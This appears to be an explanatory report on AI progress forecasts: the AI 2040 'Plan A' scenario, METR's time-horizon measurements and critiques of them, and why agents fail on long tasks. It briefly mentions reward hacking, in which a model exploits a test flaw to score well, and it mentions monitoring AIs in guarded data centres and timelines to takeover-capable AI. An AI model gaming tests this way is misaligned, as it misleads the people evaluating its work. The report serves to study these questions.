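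### How long the stage lasts

Governments could also prolong this stage. On July 9, 2026, the AI Futures Project released a second large scenario, *AI 2040*, by six people including Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. It presents "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence (AI far better than people at everything) would arrive in 2030 without government action. Larsen, who led the project, has a median estimate of 2030, while Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he expects it sooner.

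In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause new training and inspect each other's data centres. Research restarts in 2030, almost all of it in public. The two governments then set a limit on AI capabilities and raise it together, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). They pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level of the best human experts. For the next several years, large numbers of these AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centres while other AIs and people watch them.

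Under the plan, governments also favour larger training runs over algorithmic breakthroughs, according to *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the scenario (Hamamoto, 2026). They do so because they can switch off a data centre but cannot take back a leaked algorithm. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the automated researchers speed up progress mainly through better algorithms.

Hamamoto also reports Lifland's estimates of the time from an automated coder to an AI capable of taking over from humanity. Lifland's median is about one year if companies race and about six under Plan A, although he has little confidence in the exact figures. Five of the scenario's authors separately put the chance that governments carry out Plan A at 3% to 15%, and the chance of a race at 25% to 50%.

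| Account | Start and end of the period | Length | Speed-up of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, then 100% | About 3 years | Rises with the share of tasks |
| Aschenbrenner, with delays | Automated engineer to superintelligence | About 2 years | 1.5–2, then 3, then 10 or more |
| *AI 2027* | Agent-1 to Agent-4 | About 1.5 years | 1.5 to 50 |
| OpenAI's goals | Research intern to automated researcher | 1.5 years | No figure |
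| Lifland, if companies race | Automated coder to takeover-capable AI | About 1 year | No figure |
| Lifland, under Plan A | Automated coder to takeover-capable AI | About 6 years | Limited by agreement |

These periods start and end at different points, so the shortest one does not belong to the most aggressive forecast. Lifland starts counting only when AI can replace a company's coders. Most of the year and a half in *AI 2027* comes before OpenBrain's coding is fully automated. Davidson's period starts earlier still and covers cognitive work throughout the economy.

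The stage is also likely to be shorter if the speed-up is larger, because AI that does half of the coding then helps researchers build the AI that does the rest sooner. The AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, and the new model forecast full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one, in significant part because its early speed-ups were smaller.

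## Benchmarks of how long a task AI can complete

The AI Futures Project's rebuilt model, like many other forecasts, extends a trend in AI time horizons that METR has measured since March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which expresses an AI's ability in terms of human working time, because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. A manager can't tell from a score of 65% on a set of software problems how much of a programmer's work an AI could take over.

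### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks. Some come from RE-Bench, the research engineering benchmark for which the AI Futures Project predicted Agent-1's score. The others come from a broader collection called HCAST and a set of short software tasks. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can check the result.

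METR next estimates how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a single slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

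METR then runs the AI model inside a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages its work from one step to the next. After adjusting the scaffold on a few practice tasks, METR runs the model six times on every task in the main set. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

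p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the 50% time horizon. When t equals H, the chance of success is 1/2.

For example, suppose an AI makes 20 attempts at tasks of each of four lengths. These numbers are invented:

| Time a person needs | Successes out of 20 | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 19 | 95% | 94% |
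| 1 hour | 16 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 20% | 20% |

A curve with H = 4 hours and β = 1 fits these results almost exactly. It crosses 50% success at four hours and 80% at one hour, which are the AI's two time horizons. With β = 1, the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. They are 4:1 at one hour, 2:1 at two hours and 1:1 at four hours.

The same curve reaches a 99% success rate at only 2.4 minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more very short tasks, and it is hard to time people reliably on those. A few broken tasks could also change the result a lot.

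For real models, the 80% horizon is also much shorter than the 50% horizon. When METR first measured OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it found a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

### Common misreadings

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, not how long an AI can work. An AI with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much sooner, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Running all night does not show that an agent has an eight-hour horizon, because it may have spent the night on something a person could do in twenty minutes.

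A long task also has to be more than a series of short ones. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where fixing one problem reveals another that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks that are all as long as its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a task of this length after GPT-5 fails may therefore help little.

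### The trend since 2019

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line. METR also considered a logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off. But the data showed no slowdown, so small changes in the data would have greatly changed the predicted ceiling.

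In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and updated 53, which raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It then measured 14 of the models again. With the new tasks, recent progress looked faster:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
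| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

For the models from before 2023, METR kept its old estimates, so the top row changes very little.

Part of the difference between the two sets of results comes from the choice of tasks. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This made the trend steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

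Still, growth was faster after 2024 on both sets of tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the revision, points out that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. The essay attributes much of the acceleration to reinforcement learning. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used so much of companies' computing power that they could no longer expand it as quickly.

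In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AIs and dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

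The leading models went through this easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023, which had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, which had a horizon of one hour. Some of the fast growth in those years may therefore overstate how much the models improved. But the easy stretch cannot explain the later growth. Claude Opus 4.6, released about a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 12 hours, which implies a doubling time of roughly three months. Even the lowest plausible value for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, implies a doubling time of less than five months.

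Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, takes the objection further, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, unlike a thermometer's scale. If so, a straight line on METR's chart shows exponential growth in the time horizon, but not necessarily in capability itself.

### The latest estimates

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
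| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first four rows are METR's figures from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the corrected figure for Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours.

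METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview and put its 80% horizon at about three hours. When it published the result in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took an estimated 16 hours or more, so one more success or failure among them changes the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. The short tasks don't help much in measuring a strong model's limit, because it completes nearly all of them.

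The intervals widened as the models approached the end of the range. The upper bound is about four times the lower bound for GPT-5 and more than twelve times for Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. She noted that the suite had few very long tasks and that their human times were more often guesses.

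METR may be able to tell two models apart even when their intervals overlap. The intervals mostly reflect how much the estimates might change with a different set of tasks. Since all the models attempt largely the same tasks, an unusually easy set would raise all their horizons together. METR can therefore be more confident in ranking Opus 4.6 above Opus 4.5 than in estimating that Opus 4.6's horizon is close to 12 hours.

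METR released new results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's new task suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, so the predicted slowdown had not happened by then. In January, Cotra had guessed that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

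### Human times and agent software

Longer tasks are hard to add to these benchmarks because a person has to complete each one first to measure how long it takes. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler tested how much errors in the human times might matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all too long or too short by about as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. A reported horizon of 12 hours might then really be about 5 hours or 28 hours.

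The trend is more stable because a constant error affects old and new models equally. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, but the horizons still double at the same rate. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the rate. For example, if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they would be for an average professional, and METR would underestimate how fast AI is improving. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

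METR averages the times of successful attempts only, so a task that most people failed can look as easy as one that everybody finished. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, the horizons rose by between 28% and 47%. METR acknowledges a bias in the other direction, because the people it times are new to each task and probably take longer than an expert who already knows the project. It therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer.

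The scaffold, meaning the tools and instructions a model is given, also affects the result. METR compared its old evaluation software, Vivaria, with its replacement, Inspect, on the original tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 122 with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect. Some of these differences were due to chance, but o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher with Vivaria. On the January tasks, o3's horizons with the two programs were nearly equal, at 116 and 119 minutes.

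Some critics suspected that METR was underestimating models by not using the companies' own coding tools, such as Claude Code and Codex. METR had tried both and found no significant difference. So for the models METR tested, the choice of scaffold adds some uncertainty, but far too little to explain the trend.

### Clean tasks and real work

A larger uncertainty is whether results on METR's tasks carry over to ordinary work. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. Professionals know far more about their own projects than its test subjects do, other kinds of work may have very different horizons, and most jobs involve other people and goals that a computer can't score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that researchers, engineers and businesspeople nevertheless share METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion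 of knowledge workers.

Kwa and colleagues at METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. In March 2026, METR reported that many code changes that passed SWE-bench's tests were not good enough for a project to accept. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from different starting points. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so one AI might manage days of one kind of work and only minutes of another.

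For the November update, METR added open-ended tasks that require judgement, including some that matter for automating AI research. In one, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

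Designing a useful test is close to what AI researchers do when they choose an experiment, so this result is some evidence that AI systems still have weaker research taste than engineering skill. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a similar gap in tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two had the highest scores on its capabilities index.

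The writer Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He used data that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI to compare models' 80% horizons on that work with estimates of the same models' horizons on METR's tasks. The estimates for METR's tasks were 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. In another comparison, Naam's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI.

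These ratios are uncertain, partly because METR had not measured the 80% horizons that Naam used for comparison. Naam estimated them from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect AI would succeed at only 80% of them. An AI that also failed some of the possible tasks at every length would have no 80% horizon, even if it could do many long tasks. The comparison is therefore evidence of a large gap between benchmark tasks and real work, but it doesn't establish the gap's exact size.

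### From a time horizon to a date

To turn the trend into a date for automated coding, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon would be enough. Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months. It would reach a working month (about 167 hours) in about 7 months and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in about 20. If the doubling time went back to seven months, reaching them would take about 14 and 40 months. METR's data don't show which horizon is enough, and that choice alone can move the date by more than a year.

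The length of task an AI can complete also depends on the required success rate. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times its 80% horizon. If this ratio holds, AI would reach any given horizon with 80% success about nine months later than with 50%. A company might accept a 50% success rate where it can easily check the result and try again, but not where a hidden mistake could ruin a large training run.

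A gap between benchmarks and real work could delay automation in the same way. If AI's horizon is always 33 times shorter on real work than on benchmarks but doubles just as fast, it lags by about five doublings, or a year and a half. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. If so, the delay would grow too. Four months of data from one company are not enough to settle this, but the same measurements over a year or two could show whether progress on benchmarks carries over to real research.

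## Why AI systems fail more often on longer tasks

The longer a task is, the more chances an AI has to make a mistake that ruins it. If a task has 100 steps and an AI gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the task only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. This is the simplest explanation for why success falls with length on METR's tasks, but it leaves out what happens after a mistake. It also assumes that a step is no harder in a long task than in a short one.

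### Accumulating errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the number of steps an AI can manage. If p is its chance of getting one step right and s is the success rate required for the whole task, the longest task it can do has about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. With a required success rate of 50%, an AI that gets 99% of steps right can manage 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can manage 693. On a test of single steps the two would look almost equal, yet one can do tasks ten times as long as the other. Time horizons can therefore grow quickly while scores on short tests barely move.

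To find out whether length alone makes models fail, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each with a number. It then receives one word at a time and adds that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, made a mistake within 15 words in more than half of its runs.

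Models that reason before they answer did far better. Given all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one mistake in 10,000 additions. So mistakes on easy steps probably don't explain why GPT-5 failed at half of the tasks that take a person a few hours. Real tasks have harder steps, and the model may be unable to do some of them.

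### A constant rate of failure

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea of accumulating errors to METR's results without having to count steps. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, assumed that an AI has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are human working time. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive material, and its 50% time horizon H is its half-life:

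p(t) = 2^(−t/H)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An AI with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also predicts that the horizon for any other success rate q is H × ln(q) / ln(0.5), where H is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh, the 99% horizon a seventieth and the 99.9% horizon a seven-hundredth. If the 50% horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found in November 2026, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon did.

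METR's published pairs of horizons allow a check:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from a constant rate | | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5, first estimate | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first estimate | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 0.07 |
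| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | About 3 hours | 0.19 or less |

Ord had only the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were within the margin of error of his prediction. But all four models fall short of it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a version of METR's original paper, reports that 80% horizons are generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant rate would make them only about three times shorter. The models fail more often on fairly short tasks than a constant rate predicts, and less often on very long ones.

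In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate and accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added a number k for how the rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is less than 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord took this to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it gets through the start of a task, and that this is even more true of people.

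The same pattern can appear even when the failure rate is constant within each task, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an AI has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and eight hours on the rest. It will succeed at 71% of one-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, 71% at one hour would mean only 6% at eight. The failure rate seems to fall because nearly all the successes on eight-hour tasks come from the easier tasks.

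Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's cannot distinguish between these two explanations for nine of the ten leading models in the January data. GPT-5's uneven results on tasks near its time horizon show that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty.

Zhao then compared repeated attempts at the same task to see how much of the variation comes from the tasks themselves. Zhao found no sign of a falling failure rate, and signs of a rising one for most of the leading models. But that result disappeared when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed people on. It also depends on assuming that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. So it is still unclear whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work through a task.

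*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a different explanation, which fits METR's data about as well as a constant failure rate does but doesn't assume that errors accumulate. It treats a task's length as a rating of its difficulty, like a chess player's rating. The simplest version gives METR's curve with its steepness β set to 1. The 80% horizon (the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time) is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is the ratio METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

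These models' predictions differ most at high success rates. With a constant failure rate, GPT-5's first 50% horizon implies a 99% horizon of about two minutes. Drawing METR's type of curve through both of GPT-5's horizons in the table gives about 30 seconds, and Hamilton's type gives about 15 seconds. Much useful work requires 99% reliability, but Ord calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain".

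### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In Ord's original model, any serious error ends the attempt. But an agent often carries on after a mistake, and the mistake stays in its context, the text it works from.

Sinha and colleagues tested the effect by inserting wrong totals into the record of a model's earlier answers at a chosen rate, then measuring how often the model got the 100th step right. A step counted as right if the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the false answers did not make the step any harder. With an error-free record, the largest models were almost perfect at step 100. The more errors the researchers inserted, the worse the models did, including those with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

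Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to predict the most likely next words, since a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. Telling the models to check their own answers did not completely solve the problem.

Reasoning mostly removed self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. At step 100, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to get the right answer instead of continuing the text in front of them. Another is that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context, so they worked out each step afresh. Either way, self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem for today's leading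 models, which also reason, than it was for earlier ones.

In real projects, mistakes can also persist in the code. If an agent writes a faulty data-loading program, later experiments will use it, even if nothing in the model's context looks wrong.

### Memory and long inputs

A long task also fills the context with files, test results and failed attempts. Zhao designed an experiment to test whether this makes individual steps harder. The model starts with a number, and at each step it multiplies the last result by one given number and adds another. The 24-step task is the first half of the 48-step task, so any difference in the model's performance on those 24 steps must come from their being part of a longer task.

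Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs of the short task (697 of 800) but only 72% of runs of the long one (573 of 800), although those steps were identical. In a follow-up, Zhao traced most of the drop to the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, which added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, was 31.5 percentage points less accurate on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps instead of 48. The longer lists accounted for about half of that drop.

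*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) concludes instead that success falls on longer tasks because of the number of steps, not the length of the context. It draws on more than 10,000 runs of nine models, all of them small or fairly old. In one task, an agent follows a hidden chain and has to use a tool at each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with two or four links but completed only 13% of chains with 16. Mittal bases the conclusion about steps on other tasks, where shortening the model's history while keeping the number of steps the same made success fall faster as tasks got longer.

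Sinha and colleagues found that removing the history reduced self-conditioning, but in their task the model needed little from it except the last total. On a real project, shortening the history can also remove notes that the agent needs. The agent has to decide what to keep without knowing what it will need later, and neither a complete record nor a short one solves that problem.

People handle long tasks partly by learning as they work. After a month on a project, an engineer knows which parts of the code are fragile and which ideas have already failed. A language model's weights usually don't change while it works, so anything it discovers has to fit in its context or its notes. This may be why *AI 2027* uses an unfamiliar video game as an example of a simple but long task that Agent-1 fails at. The player has to work out the rules during the game and remember them hours later.

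There are signs that AI systems are getting better at recovering from mistakes. The METR paper compared failed attempts by a GPT-4 model from November 2023 with those of a later model. The later model was much better at adapting after a mistake, whereas the earlier one tended to repeat failed actions. But agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information.

### Scarce feedback in training

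Models may also be bad at long tasks because they have had little training on them. Reinforcement learning needs the results of many attempts, and each attempt at a long task takes longer to produce a result.

Lifland and Jurkovic estimated in 2025 that AI agents work about five times as fast as people on METR's tasks. At that speed, 1,000 attempts at a one-hour task take 200 hours of running time. The same number of attempts at a task that takes a person a working month would take about 33,000 hours, or nearly four years. A company can run the attempts in parallel, but each one still takes more than a day, and it is hard to tell from a single result at the end which of the thousands of decisions were good.

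Lifland told AXRP that one reason for the early date in *AI 2027* was Kokotajlo's view in 2024 that AI was already very good at most things other than long tasks, and that companies had done little training on those. Kokotajlo thought a few more orders of magnitude of such training might be enough. Time horizons have since grown faster than before, as his view would predict. But companies also improved their models in other ways over the same period, so we can't tell from the trend alone how much long-task training contributed.

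Practice on tasks with quick feedback may also teach habits that don't work when feedback is slow. On RE-Bench, the research engineering benchmark, agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked about three times. Much of the agents' success came from adjusting the initial settings and keeping whatever scored better, which isn't practical when an experiment takes a week to run.

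### From a benchmark to real research engineering

Lifland and Jurkovic tried to estimate how much these weaknesses matter for AI research. They imagined an AI that matches the best people on RE-Bench, then listed what else it would need to become a superhuman coder, with each requirement added to the earlier ones. They estimated how many months each one would take to meet at the 2024 pace of AI progress, so the wait would be shorter if progress sped up. Two professional forecasters from FutureSearch made their own estimates.

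| Gap | What the AI has to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete month-long projects 80% of the time | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | Work with files totalling over 500,000 lines, up from 20,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No supplied tests | Work from a vague description of the goal | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Interacting projects | Handle several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
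| Specialised knowledge | Do the actual projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | Overcome obstacles that nobody has thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The FutureSearch forecasters expected AI to reach month-long projects sooner than Lifland and Jurkovic did, but they were much more cautious about almost everything else. For large codebases, missing tests, interacting projects and specialised knowledge together, their medians add up to about 34 months. Lifland's add up to 12 and Jurkovic's to 8. (Medians don't add up exactly, so these totals are only a rough guide.)

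Lifland estimated that AI systems would take three months to progress to handling large codebases. In METR's tasks, the amount of code rises in proportion to the time a person needs, and Lifland judged the step up in code to be equivalent to a fourfold increase in task length, or two doublings. At three months per doubling this would take six months, which Lifland halved because nothing else about the tasks would get harder. The FutureSearch forecasters thought this was too optimistic because an AI might need to understand a million lines of code to make the right change, and companies might have to create artificial training data of that complexity, which "could be a huge challenge".

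The largest disagreement is about working without tests. Jurkovic looked at how far performance on METR's messier tasks lagged behind that on the tidier ones. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of the messy tasks of less than an hour. An earlier model had passed that rate on tidy tasks of less than an hour 15 months before. On longer tasks, the lag was only seven months. Jurkovic expected an AI that could already manage huge projects to have closed part of this gap, and so reduced the estimate to three months.

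FutureSearch expected AI systems to take 18 months to progress from working with tests to working without them, partly because of memory. Without tests, an AI has to work out what dozens of colleagues want, and their wishes may conflict or change. Lifland's range for this gap was from less than one month to 45 months. Lifland also acknowledged being repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improved on tasks that are easy to check, and by how little of that progress carried over to real work. METR found in November 2026 that models could not design useful new tests of AI, which suggests that the gap is still open and gives some support to the longer estimate.

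### Why horizons might grow faster than exponentially

Lifland thinks some increases in task length require few new abilities. An AI has to learn many separate skills to go from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks. But an AI that can do a 100-year project can already plan, notice its mistakes and change its approach when stuck, so it would need little more to do a 500-year project.

Correcting errors is probably the most important of these abilities. If the AI that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps could find and repair nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.1% of its steps would leave an unrepaired mistake, and its success rate on a 100-step task would rise from 37% to 90%. It could also do tasks ten times as long at any given success rate. It would still fail more often on longer tasks, though, unless it caught practically every mistake.

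People's results fit this idea. In METR's data, people succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded at about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also notes that the people varied in ability, which could produce the same pattern even if nobody corrected mistakes.

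Lifland also argues that if AI eventually becomes better than the best people at practically every task, it should succeed more than half the time on tasks of any length, so its 50% horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so at some point each doubling would have to take less time than the one before.

In the original forecasting model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last when growth is faster than exponential. If the first doubling takes d months, infinitely many doublings take

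d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = d / (1 − 0.9) = 10d

months. With Lifland and Jurkovic's starting value of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. But if each doubling takes only 1% less time, the total is 100d, or more than 37 years. Lifland acknowledges that this number is very hard to set, and chooses it mainly by intuition about how much harder some lengths are than others. The newer model applies the shortening to growth in effective compute instead of calendar time, so a slowdown in compute would also delay the result.

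In April 2025 Lifland gave exponential and faster-than-exponential growth a 45% chance each, and Jurkovic gave faster-than-exponential growth 40%. Lifland now gives it about 90%, but the measurements don't clearly favor it. METR compared an exponential curve with a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity on a definite date, and the exponential fitted the results up to March 2025 much better. Growth has sped up since then, but a single acceleration around 2024, when companies expanded reinforcement learning, could look much the same as doubling times that keep getting shorter.

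The theory also predicts that as AI gets better at handling length itself, its success rate should fall less steeply as tasks get longer, which would make the 80% horizon a smaller share of the 50% horizon. That share was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.6 than for GPT-5, but the figures for Claude Mythos Preview are compatible with almost no change from GPT-5. Lifland told AXRP that the flattening was "maybe not happening yet".

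Filan, the podcast's host, pointed out that whether an AI's horizon can be infinite also depends on how the horizon is defined. If only one person in 10,000 can solve a certain kind of problem, and that person needs an hour, METR would count it as a one-hour task. An AI that solved such problems 30% of the time would be far better at them than people in general, but its 50% horizon on these tasks would be less than an hour. Lifland prefers to assume that the person attempting a task always finishes eventually, which would make the human times for such tasks much longer.

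### Splitting long tasks into short ones

If AI does badly at long tasks, a manager can give it short ones. People get useful work out of Agent-1 this way in *AI 2027*, and Zhao's experiment shows why it can help. When Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and presented the remaining 24 steps as a new task, its error rate on those steps fell to about what it was on an ordinary short task.

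The benefit of dividing a long task into parts depends on someone being able to tell whether each part is correct. Suppose an AI gets 99% of steps right and a manager divides a 100-step task into ten equal parts. If nobody checks the parts, the chance of success is 37%, the same as for the undivided task. If the manager spots every faulty part and has the AI redo it once, the chance rises to 91%. If the manager misses half of the faulty parts, the chance is 58%.

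Asking again also helps only if the second attempt has a real chance of working. These figures are based on the assumption that the AI fails at random, but GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. On such tasks, a manager gains nothing by asking again and has to divide the work further or do it themselves.

Some work doesn't divide well into smaller tasks. In debugging, for example, the manager can't list the tasks in advance because they depend on what the AI finds. In research, whoever decides what to try next needs to know what went wrong before, so handing each experiment to a new agent can lose the most useful information.

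If one AI managed a project by passing work to other AIs and checking the results, each worker would have a short task and a clean context. The manager would still face the same long task, although with fewer details to remember. It would have to keep track of the whole project for weeks and recognise faulty work, often without a test to rely on.

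## How faster coding translates into faster research

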